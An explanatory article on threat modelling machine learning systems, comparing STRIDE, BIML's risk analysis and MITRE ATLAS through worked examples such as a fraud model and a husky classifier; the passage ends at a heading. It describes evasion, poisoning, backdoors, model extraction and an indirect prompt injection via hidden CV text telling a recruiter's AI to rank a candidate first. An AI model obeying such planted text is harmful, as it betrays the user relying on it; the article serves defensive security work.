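# Security frameworks for machine learning systems: how they work and how architectures change the analysis

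## What a security analysis asks, and what changes when a component is learned

A security framework is an organised way to find out what an attacker could steal or damage in a system, who would want to do so, and what already protects it. Software engineers developed the older frameworks for programs whose rules people write by hand. A machine learning system has at least one learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a spam filter, a face recogniser or a chatbot. The older frameworks still apply because the system runs on ordinary servers and networks, but some of their assumptions fail at the learned component. *Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture* (Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) names six organisations with frameworks made for machine learning and reports little consistency between those frameworks.

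### The steps of a conventional analysis

Practitioners call the core activity of a security analysis threat modelling. The *Threat Modeling Project* from OWASP, a non-profit software security community, describes it as a way to identify threats to something worth protecting, work out what would reduce them, and explain both to other people. A small online shop can illustrate the process.

The analyst first lists the assets, meaning anything worth protecting. The shop's assets include card numbers, customer accounts, a stock database and the ability to take orders on a busy day. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* lists machine learning models, training data, credit card data and medical images as example assets, along with intangible ones such as customer trust.

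Next, the analyst draws a data flow diagram, which shows the system's processes, its data stores, the outside parties and the flows between them. Here the diagram includes the customer's browser, the web server, the database and the payment company. The analyst then marks trust boundaries, where data or commands pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. People often draw these as dashed red lines, according to course material from Tufts University. One boundary runs between the browser and the server, because customers control their own browsers and can send whatever they like. The attack surface is all the points where an outsider can put something in or take something out.

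The analyst then follows each flow in the drawing and lists what could go wrong. A customer could edit the price in the order before sending it. Someone could forge the payment company's confirmation. Someone could also place so many fake orders that no stock is left for real customers.

Next the analyst rates the threats. Marchal and colleagues express risk as a function of asset value, threat and vulnerability (a weakness that someone can exploit), such as their product. In practice people often multiply two guesses, impact and likelihood. Suppose the shop scores both from 1 to 5. Edited prices get 3 × 5 = 15 and theft of the card database gets 5 × 2 = 10, so the prices come first, even though the theft would do more harm. If the likelihood of theft were 4 instead of 2, it would score 20 and come first. The ranking therefore depends on the analyst's intuition about likelihood, and Marchal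 and colleagues warn that few security experts have developed that intuition for attacks on machine learning.

The last part of the analysis covers controls, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit an attack. The server can ignore the submitted price and look up its own, which prevents the fraud, or it can raise an alarm when the two prices differ, which detects it. The shop's security posture is how well it is protected at a given time, judged from its assets, threats, weaknesses and controls. The analysis is written up as a threat model, which states what needs protection, who attacks, and what the attackers want, know and can do. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, an older guide, recommends repeating the work because nobody finds every threat in a single pass and applications keep changing.

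To be thorough, the analyst considers three properties of each asset. An asset has confidentiality if only authorised parties can read it, integrity if it remains unchanged, and availability if it is accessible when someone needs it. Stolen card numbers violate confidentiality, an edited price violates integrity, and a crashed checkout violates availability. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) adds five more properties for language model applications: safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and "agency control", which means that a model cannot act beyond its user's intent or its own permissions.

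### What the different frameworks produce

People use "framework" for documents with quite different outputs, so it helps to ask what a team has after applying one.

- Design-review methods take one particular design and yield a list of threats to it. STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six threat types, is a well-known example.
- Attack catalogues record, step by step, what attackers and researchers have done to real systems. The American non-profit MITRE keeps one for AI, called ATLAS.
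- Attack taxonomies sort possible attacks into classes and fix their names. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used one, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.
- Scoring and graph methods yield a number for each threat, or a map of the routes by which an attacker could reach an asset.
- Control frameworks yield a list of measures or outcomes against which an organisation checks itself. Marchal and colleagues counted 114 controls in the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, arranges its guidance on AI by the outcomes of the institute's general Cybersecurity Framework.

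One kind of framework cannot easily replace another. A team with a catalogue of attacks but no drawing of its own system cannot tell which entries apply, and a team that has ticked every control may never have discussed what an attacker would want to steal. Within threat modelling, however, the OWASP developer guide accepts techniques such as attack trees and data flow diagrams, because it says no one technique fits every case.

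Since an executive order of September 2026, US agencies have mostly written "super intelligence (SI)" for AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and document titles have changed to match. NIST (2026) released the newest draft of the taxonomy for comment on 9 November as an "SI Report". The draft concentrates on agents, which are models connected to tools and memory that take actions towards a goal over several steps.

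### A machine learning system from data to monitoring

Suppose the shop now adds a model that scores each order for fraud and holds back the suspicious ones. The table covers the model's lifecycle, roughly following the pipeline that Marchal and colleagues describe.

| Stage | What happens | Assets |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The shop gathers past orders and buys a list of addresses with a history of fraud | The data sources, the records, the labels that mark which orders were fraudulent |
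| Training | A program adjusts the model's parameters until its scores match the labels | Training code, outside software libraries, any pre-trained model the team starts from, the machines |
| Validation | The team tests the model on orders that it kept out of training | The held-back data, the test results |
| Model storage | The team saves the finished model as a file | The parameters (also called weights), the software that loads them |
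| Serving | The checkout sends each order to the model and receives a score | The query interface, the inputs, the scores |
| Monitoring | Staff watch scores and complaints, and retrain the model when it slips | Logs, alarm settings, the ability to go back to an earlier version |

At the serving stage, a language model application's assets also include the operator's standing instructions, the documents the model reads and the credentials for any tools it can use.

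If the shop retrains its model every month on the previous month's orders, the model's life cycle becomes a loop, and a stranger who places an order can slightly influence the next model. The trust boundary between browser and server then also protects the training data, which the original diagram of the shop would not have shown.

Marchal and colleagues group the assets by how well conventional security measures protect them. Libraries, platforms, and the query interface are much the same as in any software, and the usual measures work for them. Inputs, outputs, and the model have counterparts in ordinary programs but behave differently. Data sources, training and validation data, and pre-trained models are specific to machine learning.

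Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divide the life of a language model system more finely, into eight stages, and also treat the stages as security boundaries. They do this because people use "poisoning" for corrupting a tool's description, the pre-training text, or the documents that the model consults, although each case needs a different defence.

### The main families of attack

Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that the model produces a wrong output. Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers defeated a road sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs, without changing anything on the classifier's own computer.

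In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts training data, a model or a source that the model reads, and the misbehaviour appears later. A spammer who opens a hundred mail accounts and marks the spam in each as "not spam" is trying to poison the filter. In a variant called a backdoor, the model behaves normally until the input contains a pattern the attacker chose, such as a small white square in a picture.

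Model extraction means rebuilding a model's behaviour or parameters from its answers to queries. A rival could send fifty thousand addresses to a paid house-price estimator and train a copy on the prices it returns.

Training-data leakage occurs when a model reveals information about its training data. For example, a language model given the first half of someone's email signature may supply their real telephone number if the signature was in its training text. A subtler attack, membership inference, reveals only whether a particular record was in the training set. This is still harmful when the training set is a clinic's patient list, because it shows that someone was a patient there.

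Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that the model follows against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, a job applicant might hide a line of white text in a CV that tells the recruiter's AI assistant to rank this candidate first. The recruiter can't see the line, but the model reads it. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrives inside a document; in direct prompt injection, the user types the instruction. An injection can aim to jailbreak a model, which means getting it to break its safety rules, but Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish the two terms because an injection may also aim to steal data or misuse a tool.

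### Assumptions that fail for learned components

A programmer who learns that the server trusts the browser's price can find the responsible line, change it and expect the rest of the program to work as before. A fraud model has no such line because its behaviour comes from all its parameters together, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code. One repair, adversarial training, is to retrain the model on correctly labelled examples of the attack. Vassilev and colleagues count this among the more promising defences against evasion, but it usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Repairs in this field have also often failed to last. The same taxonomy cites researchers who circumvented 13 published defences, and others who got past ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs.

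Conventional review also relies on a specification, even if it is unwritten. For example, the price charged must equal the price in the catalogue. As Marchal and colleagues point out, engineers turn to machine learning where they cannot write such rules down. They therefore cannot easily write a rule for hostile inputs either. An image system can check a picture's dimensions and colour depth, but a photograph of a road sign altered with stickers passes both checks.

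Security engineers also try to keep data separate from commands. If a web form lets a customer's text run as a database command, that is a familiar bug with a known fix. Training mixes the two by design, because whoever supplies the data supplies part of the model's behaviour, and any tampering before training carries over into the model. The model can also reveal what was in its training data, even if the original files are encrypted. Language models continue to mix data and commands in everyday use, because the application joins untrusted text to a prompt from a more trusted party and the model receives both in one input.

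Attackers can also exploit the model's errors. Suppose the fraud model is right about 999 of every 1,000 orders held back for testing. That may be excellent for ordinary trade, but attackers look for an order the model gets wrong and then place it repeatedly. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent evasion techniques that rely only on sending queries and reading the answers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Tests on held-back data give statistical evidence about average behaviour, but they cannot prove that the model is correct on every possible input.

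The difference between conventional and learned components is easy to overstate. Few conventional programs have a complete specification, and nobody tests them on every input. Learned components also have some guarantees. Randomised smoothing, which takes a model's most likely answer when random noise is added to the input, can prove for some inputs that no change below a certain size will alter the result. Still, Vassilev and colleagues note that modern cryptography often rests on formal proofs of security, while widely used machine learning algorithms have no proofs of that strength.

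Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what any fixed formal system can prove. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extended it to adversarial prompts and showed that no robust set of guardrails exists. NIST (2026) concluded in June that the proof supports a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. Making an attacker's search slow and expensive is still worthwhile, because a proof that some successful prompt exists does not by itself establish how long it will take to find.

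### An attack that breaks no conventional control

A fraudster has an account at the shop and a stolen card. The login is valid and the connection is encrypted. The order is well formed, the server looks up the correct price, the database rejects every unauthorised request and the log records everything. The model file is identical to the one the team approved. But the fraudster has learned from a few small trial orders that the model rarely flags modest purchases sent to long-standing addresses. The next order fits that pattern, so the model gives it a low score and the shop ships the goods.

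An analyst who uses only the conventional definition of integrity would report no breach here, because no asset differs from its original state. Vassilev and colleagues instead define an integrity violation by its outcome. It occurs when an attacker makes the system perform badly against its intended objectives and produce the predictions the attacker wants.

Recorded cases look much like this, and many are crude. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that its image classifier had marked as uncertain. They were made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. The count leaves out any page that the detector confidently passed, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to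 fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. The figure does not show how many worked, but US prosecutors later described a New Jersey man who got fake driving licences past the same service using various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

The older controls are still necessary. An attacker with an administrator's stolen password may be able to copy the model, replace it or rewrite its training data without using any of the techniques above. Marchal and colleagues therefore call the security of the systems that train and run models paramount.

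## An image classifier reviewed with STRIDE and with architectural risk analysis

With STRIDE, an analyst checks each part of a design against six threat types. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg defined the list at Microsoft for conventional software. An image classifier served over the web is a good first test of STRIDE on machine learning, because most of the system is conventional software and only one part is learned.

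### Going through a diagram with six letters

The analyst starts from a data flow diagram, whose elements are external entities, processes, data stores and data flows. Not every threat type applies to every element. A data flow, for example, has no permissions for an attacker to raise. *STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani) matches each threat type to the security property it violates, and *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Jaal and Bahsi) lists the elements each type applies to.

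| Threat type | What the attacker does | Property lost | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone or something else | Authenticity | External entities, processes |
| Tampering | Changes data or code without permission | Integrity | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Repudiation | Denies an action, and nobody can prove otherwise | Non-repudiation | External entities, processes, data stores |
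| Information disclosure | Reads something confidential | Confidentiality | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unusable | Availability | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains permissions that were meant for others | Authorisation | Processes |

Suppose a website tells visitors whether the photo they upload shows a husky. A simple diagram of the system has two external entities (the visitor, and an image search service that supplies training photos), two processes (the training program and the web server), two data stores (the photo folder and the model file) and seven data flows. An analyst who applies STRIDE to each element considers two types of threat for each external entity, six for each process, four for each data store and three for each data flow, which gives 2 × 2 + 2 × 6 + 2 × 4 + 7 × 3 = 45 combinations.

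The interaction approach is quicker because the analyst looks only at the flows that cross a trust boundary. If one boundary surrounds everything the site's owner runs, just three flows cross it: the training photos coming in, the visitor's photo coming in and the answer going out. Jaal and Bahsi recommend the element-by-element approach for small and medium systems because it covers more, and the interaction approach for large ones.

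The position of the boundaries matters in both approaches. Even when they go by element, Jaal and Bahsi leave out any element that exchanges nothing across a boundary, because they assume it is in a trusted zone. With a single boundary around the whole site, the model file is left out. Adding a second boundary between the training machine and the web server brings it back into the analysis, because the file now passes from one zone to another.

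### One threat for each letter

A security researcher built a site like this, called Husky AI, and published its threat model in Embrace the Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*. The training photos come from Bing image search. The other assets are the stored model, the public web interface, the notebook with the training code, the key for the Bing service and the SSH keys engineers use to log in to the machines. Microsoft's threat modelling tool generated 96 threats from the diagram. The researcher found the list thorough but repetitive, and suggests also brainstorming with the engineers to find at least one threat of each type for every asset.

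These are six of the published threats, one per letter. Several of them carry more than one letter in the original.

| Letter | Threat to Husky AI | Protection at the time |
|---|---|---|
| S | Someone on the network poses as the image service and slips malicious pictures into the training set | Good: the program uses an encrypted connection and checks the server's identity |
| T | An intruder alters the training photos on disk | Partial: few people have access, but nothing checks the files for changes |
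| R | Someone changes the model file and denies it | None |
| I | An intruder copies the model | The researcher accepts the risk |
| D | An intruder deletes the training photos | Partial: the owner can download them again |
| E | A malformed picture overflows the memory of the image-processing code and lets the attacker run commands | None: the researcher considered isolating this code but had not done so |

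The exercise revealed gaps. Embrace the Red notes that people often forget repudiation, and in this case nobody could have determined who last updated the model. Most of the listed threats come with a suggested test. For repudiation, a friendly attacker retrains the model with a backdoor, and the team tries to prove who did it.

Almost any security engineer could have produced these six entries, because the only machine learning fact they require is that altered photos lead to an altered model.

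### A photo that fits no letter

A visitor can also upload many photos, or small variations on one photo, until the site misclassifies something as a husky. Embrace the Red easily matched most machine learning attacks to STRIDE but had trouble with this one. The post's discussion treats it as spoofing, because the attacker tricks the algorithm, but the list at the end puts it under tampering.

Other specialists also disagree about how to classify the attack, linking it to four of the six STRIDE categories. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, compare it to a remote elevation of privilege when the attacker obtains a particular wrong answer, and to a temporary denial of service when any wrong answer will do. Jaal and Bahsi call it tampering. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, discuss it mainly as spoofing of the image source.

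The reason is that the photo, like the fraudster's order at the online shop, breaks no rule. Visitors may edit their own photos, and the owner built the form to receive them. The element table does not help either, because it assigns only spoofing and repudiation to external entities such as the visitor.

Some attacks do fit a STRIDE category, such as tampering. Microsoft's companion list of machine learning failures includes adding noise to an X-ray image, which it describes as needing no special privileges. Adam Shostack, who wrote a 2014 book on threat modelling, disputes this in the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020). He argues that the attacker needs write permission to put the altered X-ray back into the hospital's image store, so the attack involves ordinary tampering. His objection holds for the hospital but not for Husky AI, where the attacker supplies the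 picture. Shostack asks for a diagram that shows the attacker's position, which would settle which case applies.

The choice of letter matters mainly because the letters are there to prompt analysts to look for attacks. None of them prompts an engineer to ask whether a valid photo might get a wrong answer. Shostack writes that he would not generally expect a STRIDE analysis to uncover such attacks unless the analysts had special training. He is an experienced practitioner, but confirming his expectation would take experiments with STRIDE users.

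### Microsoft's extra questions

Marshall and colleagues wrote their document to supplement Microsoft's existing threat modelling practice. Security engineers and data scientists seldom have the same skills, so the document provides questions for them to discuss together. It then catalogues attacks on machine learning, listing for each one countermeasures, a severity and a "traditional parallel" that a security engineer will recognise.

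The main change is that reviewers should assume an attacker has already compromised both the training data and whoever supplies it. Under this assumption, a threat to Husky AI that looked resolved is still open. The program checks that it is connected to the real image service, but that service can still deliver misleading photos that somebody put on the web. The first question on Microsoft's list is "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?", and the published Husky AI threat model contains no answer.

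Other questions are whether the team can return to an earlier version of the model and whether the model reveals its confidence scores. Scores help an attacker a great deal because they show whether a change moved an image closer to the label the attacker wants, which a plain "no" would not. If the site reports that a picture of a cat is 12% likely to be a husky, and 15% after a small change, the attacker knows to continue in that direction.

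The catalogue rates an attack as critical if the attacker chooses the wrong answer and as important, one step lower, if the wrong answer is random. Similarly, it rates data poisoning as critical if it makes the model get particular examples wrong and as important if it spoils the dataset in general. Marshall and colleagues compare the critical kind of poisoning to a compromised machine that stays on the network. They class membership inference as a privacy issue and leave the response to privacy staff.

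One suggested countermeasure is a minimum wait between queries, which Husky AI did not have. Even with a ten-second wait, an attack that needs 1,000 queries would take less than three hours, so the wait mostly gives someone more time to notice. Husky AI's owner had accepted theft of the model as a low risk. That was reasonable when theft was considered alone, since only an upload limit had kept the weights from being published, but an attacker who has the weights can also avoid the query limit by testing pictures on their own computer. Marshall and colleagues add that attackers can sometimes prepare their inputs on a different model and then use them against the target, in which case the owner may see no suspicious traffic.

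Shostack welcomed the supplement but had several criticisms. He would rephrase its long list of review questions for the design stage, because such a list suggests that a security adviser arrives at the end of a project, when changes are expensive. Three of the eight questions about harm to customers concern trolling or bad publicity, and he found very little about bias. He also thought some of the advice was less new than it looked. For instance, asking whether the team trains on data from users is close to asking whether its diagram includes the training data.

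### From a failure to a letter

In 2021 Mauri and Damiani proposed STRIDE-AI, a method that starts from a system's assets. (A different method for generative AI, from 2026, has the same name.) It draws on failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to study the safety of products such as cars and aircraft. The analyst writes down what each asset is supposed to do, how it could fail, and the causes and effects of each failure. Each failure means that the asset has lost a security property, and each property corresponds to a STRIDE letter.

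They tried the method on a system that predicts equipment failures for a European solar energy company. One asset is the stream of labelled training data, which has the following chain.

1. The data should teach the model to tell the different cases apart.
2. It fails if someone removes enough records, adds enough false ones or changes enough labels, because the model then draws the line between the cases in the wrong place.
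3. Data with these faults lacks integrity or authenticity.
4. The matching letters are T for tampering and S for spoofing.
5. The analyst and the developers then work out what an attacker would need in order to carry out each threat.

The last step produced the most useful finding, which was that the signatures on the training data do not cover the labels. Cards at the power stations sign every sensor reading, so an outsider cannot easily add false readings, and the analysts could rule out that route. But the company adds the labels later, on its own platform, and an attacker who gets into the platform can flip them without changing any readings. An engineer who had heard only that "the training data is signed" would probably have missed this.

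Mauri and Damiani ranked the threats with DREAD, an older Microsoft scheme that scores damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Tampering scored 7, 2, 6, 2 and 5, an average of 4.4. Spoofing scored 5, 2, 4, 2 and 7, an average of 4.0. Two more points for spoofing would have made the averages equal. The method's inventors note that DREAD is no longer recommended as the only rating, because different people score the same threat differently.

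STRIDE-AI also redefines the six properties for models. Its definition of confidentiality compares a model *F* with a second model *F′*, trained on the same data except that a random record replaces one record *e*. The training data is confidential if someone who observes *F* in use can infer no more about *e* than someone who observes *F′*. Some models fail this test because of how they work. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, answers each query by looking up the most similar training example, so anyone who receives the model also receives the training data.

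The new definitions are less useful for identifying the threat of a photo that fools Husky AI. Integrity means that no *unauthorised* party changes or adds information, but the site invites visitors to add photos. Authorisation means that only authorised parties submit inputs, and the visitor is authorised. Availability means that the model's outputs are useful and clearly distinguishable from random noise, which is still true if the model gets one odd photo wrong. STRIDE-AI covers the attack in its table of known attacks, under raw data, but integrity is not among the properties listed for that asset. An analyst would therefore find the threat by reading the table and could not easily derive it from the definitions.

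### Where the model goes in the drawing

Jaal and Bahsi criticise STRIDE-AI for using a non-standard diagram that isn't clearly connected to the threats, and they think failure analysis is hard for security staff with no background in safety. Their own 2025 method keeps ordinary STRIDE and focuses on drawing the system properly.

Jaal and Bahsi noticed that some earlier studies had drawn the model as an external entity. The element table lists only spoofing and repudiation for external entities, so an analyst who follows it never considers that someone might alter or steal the model. Jaal and Bahsi instead draw the collection of stored models as a data store, because it answers requests and does not start connections itself. They draw data preparation, training, tuning and performance monitoring each as a process.

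The example is a health system in which sensors at a patient's home send blood sugar, heart rate and oxygen readings to a hospital, where a model helps doctors make decisions. Its diagram has 10 processes, 2 external entities, 2 data stores and 25 data flows. The parts related to machine learning yielded 18 threats, 10 conventional and 8 specific to learned components.

Covering both kinds of threat in one diagram makes it easier to see how one can lead to the other. For example, an attacker might listen in on the connection that carries patient data to the model. This is information disclosure, and already a serious breach of privacy. The attacker can also use the captured queries and outputs to train a substitute model, then use the substitute to design readings that fool the real one, which is tampering. An analysis that left eavesdropping to the network team and evasion to the data scientists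 could easily miss this link.

Jaal and Bahsi checked their results by surveying four experts from their own professional networks. All four agreed that the threats were relevant. They also named threats missing from the list, including insiders, privilege escalation and backdoors. The survey is better evidence that the 18 threats are sensible than that the list is complete. Jaal and Bahsi acknowledge that there is no reference list of all relevant threats to compare theirs with.

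### A threat matrix for pedestrian detection

Zhang and colleagues applied STRIDE to a system that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars. They ignored the standard element table and rated all six threat types for each of 16 elements. Each of the 96 cells has a letter for likelihood and a colour for severity. Rating every combination is one way to avoid the external entity problem, because they could rate tampering with the outside source of images as highly likely, a combination the standard table omits.

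Only six of the 96 cells in the matrix have a high likelihood. Five belong to the image source and the flow that brings its data into the system, and the sixth is denial of service against the final detection step. The accompanying text also describes a high risk to that step from inputs designed to hide pedestrians, but the matrix rates tampering there as only medium. This attack has no STRIDE category of its own, and it seems to have been left out of the table.

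The team then tested defences against three attacks. In the poisoning attack, some labels in the training data mark a tree or a streetlight as a pedestrian. The other two attacks change the picture at the time of use. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, works out for every pixel whether making it brighter or darker would increase the model's error, and moves it a small step in that direction:

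*altered picture* = *picture* + ε × sign(∇*L*)

Here *L* is the model's error, ∇*L* is its rate of change with respect to each pixel, and ε is the size of the step. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the step of 0.03 used in the test is about 8 of 256 brightness levels, which people barely notice. DeepFool, the third attack, looks for the smallest change to a picture that makes the model give a different answer.

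The table gives the average miss rate, the share of pedestrians the system fails to detect, across several limits on false alarms. It covers pedestrians who are more than 50 pixels tall and mostly visible.

| Condition | Without defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoning, 10% of labels | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| FGSM and DeepFool together | 61.4% | 22.8% |

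The defences, chiefly adversarial training, clearly help against FGSM and DeepFool. But even when no one is attacking, the defended system misses slightly more pedestrians than before and takes 47 milliseconds per image instead of 39. FGSM and DeepFool are also standard attacks, and attackers who design images specifically to get past these defences may do better, as they have against many published defences.

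The experiment tests the defences, not the threat analysis. Poisoning and altered pictures were the best-known attacks in the field long before anyone filled in the matrix. Zhang and colleagues report that they chose adversarial training after a data scientist showed in a meeting that FGSM worked on the model. As Shostack would expect, the threat came up because someone in the meeting already knew about it.

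### Looking for design flaws

Researchers at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) instead look for weaknesses in the design itself, whether or not anyone attacks them (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020, *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*). They argue that an unreliable system cannot be secure, so a badly chosen test set belongs in a security analysis. In slides about the work, McGraw explains that the institute avoids the usual term "adversarial machine learning" because it implies an attacker, and some security risks do not need one.

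The analysis divides a generic machine learning system into nine components: raw data in the world, dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, the model, the inference algorithm (the program that runs the finished model on new inputs) and outputs. McGraw and colleagues identified 78 risks, including some that arise only in the system as a whole. Raw data has the most risks, with 13, and the researchers consider data the most important aspect of security in these systems, well ahead of the learning algorithm. An engineer uses the list by matching the parts of a real system to the nine components and reviewing the risks of each.

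The table applies their ten leading risks to the husky site.

| Risk | What it means | On the husky site |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Someone designs an input that the model gets wrong | A doctored photo of a cat passes as a husky |
| Data poisoning | Someone manipulates the training data | Misleading photos get into the training folder |
| Online system manipulation | Users gradually mislead a model that keeps learning while in use | Not a risk, because Husky AI does not learn from uploads |
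| Transfer learning attack | The ready-made model that a team builds on is compromised or unsuitable | A risk if the owner starts from someone else's model |
| Data confidentiality | Outsiders extract sensitive training data from the model | Minor, because the photos are public |
| Data trustworthiness | The data source is unreliable or unsuitable | An image search may return the wrong animals |
| Reproducibility | Nobody can repeat the result | Without a record of the settings, the owner cannot rebuild the model |
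| Overfitting | The model memorises its training examples | It does well on photos it has seen and badly on visitors' photos |
| Encoding integrity | The way people prepare the data biases the model | If the husky photos are sharper than the others, the model may learn sharpness |
| Output integrity | Someone gets between the model and the user of its answers | An intruder changes "no" to "husky" on the way to the visitor |

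Several of these need no attacker at all, and STRIDE has no letter for them.

BIML also classifies attacks, separately from risks, by whether the attacker manipulates the system or extracts information from it, and whether they do so through the training data, the inputs or the model. The photo that fools Husky AI falls into one of the six resulting categories, input manipulation. Reviewers don't have to decide whether the visitor had permission, because BIML's categories, unlike STRIDE's, aren't defined by broken rules about identity, permission and access.

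### The same site under both methods

Among its raw data risks, BIML mentions a well-known classifier that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but detected snow instead. Husky AI could have the same fault. If most of its husky photos show snow and most of the others do not, the model can score well in tests without learning anything about dogs. No one has spoofed or tampered with anything, so the system would pass a STRIDE review. The flaw also makes an attack easier, because attackers would no longer need a thousand queries or any mathematics, only a photo of some other animal in the snow.

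The evaluation component has a related problem. If the test photos come from the same image search as the training photos, the two sets may be so similar that the test mostly measures how well the classifier memorized the training photos. The owner would then overestimate its accuracy for visitors. BIML advises measuring how much the sets overlap and writing down the decision.

STRIDE covers the system around the model better. The BIML list has entries for insiders and for the machines that host a model, but it refers to the rest as "the usual pile of computer security stuff" and does not analyze it. An engineer who used only that list might never check the image-processing code for memory overflows or ask who could add an SSH key to the server. The list also has no separate risk for repudiation, so the engineer could easily have missed that changes to the model were not recorded.

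The two methods also require different amounts of effort. In the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday*, Shostack compares BIML's 78 risks to a library, whereas STRIDE is a prompt that people can remember during a meeting. He found that some of BIML's entries overlap, such as data confidentiality and data storage. Some entries describe what an attacker does, some describe what goes wrong, and some are consequences, such as legal trouble. He concludes that BIML has published an analysis more than a tool for making one, though someone could build a tool from it. He expects it to suit specialists in machine learning security better than ordinary engineers, and says this could be tested.

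For a site as small as Husky AI, it probably makes sense to draw the diagram and go through it with STRIDE first, then use the BIML list for the parts that involve data, training and testing. Microsoft's questions cover some of the same risks and take less time. A reviewer using them would have considered the poisoned photos and the confidence scores, but probably not the snow.

### When the model belongs to a vendor

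BIML published a second analysis on 24 January 2024, which identifies 81 risks in large language models. The news site of the security company Duo reported that it singles out ten of them, beginning with recursive pollution, in which a model's output ends up on the web and later models train on it, errors included. The 2020 analysis already contained a version of this risk and gave the example of Google Translate, which was rumoured to have learned from its own translations. Other leading risks are prompt manipulation and data debt, which builds up when a training set is too large for anyone to check properly.

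In a talk on the analysis, McGraw said that 23 of the 81 risks (28%) lie inside the vendor's model. Users cannot control these risks and often do not know about them, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models*. McGraw told TechTarget in *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models* that further training on a company's own data does not remove them.

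The husky site would have this problem if its owner replaced the home-made classifier with a vendor's general model and sent it each photo with the question "Is this a husky?" The vendor would then hold the raw data, the assembly process, the datasets, the learning algorithm, the model and the inference algorithm. The owner could still watch the inputs and outputs and test the model with photos of known animals, including huskies on grass and cats in the snow. These tests might reveal that the model detects snow instead of huskies. They would be much less likely to reveal a backdoor that responds only to a pattern the attacker chose, and the owner could not inspect the training data for signs of one.

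STRIDE has the same difficulty, because the vendor's model really is an external entity in the owner's diagram. STRIDE's element table lists only spoofing and repudiation for external entities, so the vendor has to find the threats that Jaal and Bahsi identified by drawing the model as a data store. As a remedy, BIML proposes regulation requiring vendors to disclose how they build their models, what data they use and how the models work.

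## Recorded attacks on AI systems catalogued in MITRE ATLAS

STRIDE and the BIML list both start from a design, and in practice reviewers tend to find only the attacks that at least one of them already knows about. A catalogue of recorded attacks can supply some of that knowledge. MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) has the same form as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. Security teams use both as threat intelligence, which is evidence of how attackers work that helps defenders decide what to prepare for.

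### Tactics and techniques

ATT&CK describes an intrusion as a series of steps, each with a tactic (what the attacker wants at that point) and a technique (how they get it). Suppose someone breaks into the online shop's office network. They email an employee a fake invoice (the tactic is initial access and the technique is phishing). The attachment runs a script (execution), which restarts whenever the computer does (persistence). The script collects saved passwords (credential access), and the intruder uses one to reach the customer database (lateral movement) and copies it out (exfiltration).

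This division is useful because gangs that use different malware often share steps. An organization that can detect someone collecting saved passwords may catch either of two such gangs. MITRE's analysts draw the entries from reports of real intrusions. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list new campaigns against US water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

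MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue's July 2026 data file, has 16 tactics. Fourteen of them correspond to tactics in ATT&CK: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, defence evasion, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, command and control, exfiltration and impact. The match is no longer exact, because MITRE's April *Updates* (2026) split ATT&CK's defence evasion into stealth and defence impairment, and the July ATLAS file still lists defence evasion as one tactic.

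The other two tactics exist only in ATLAS. AI model access covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, from complete knowledge of its internals to physical presence in front of a camera that supplies its input. AI attack staging covers preparations aimed at the model, such as poisoning it or training a substitute to practise on. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft testers attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. They queried the model until they could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy mishandled, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. MITRE notes that some staging is difficult to defend against because it happens offline.

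ATLAS has a single technique for evading a model and lists it under three tactics: initial access, defence evasion and impact. Fraudsters gained initial access to a tax system by buying personal details and face photos on a black market and animating the photos to fool its face recognition. They then sent false invoices. MITRE counted the technique as defence evasion when researchers got malware past a detector, and as impact when others made translation services drop sentences or produce vulgar text. The photo that fools Husky AI, which specialists linked to four different STRIDE categories, fits easily into both the evasion technique and BIML's category of input manipulation.

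### Mitigations, case studies and the maturity label

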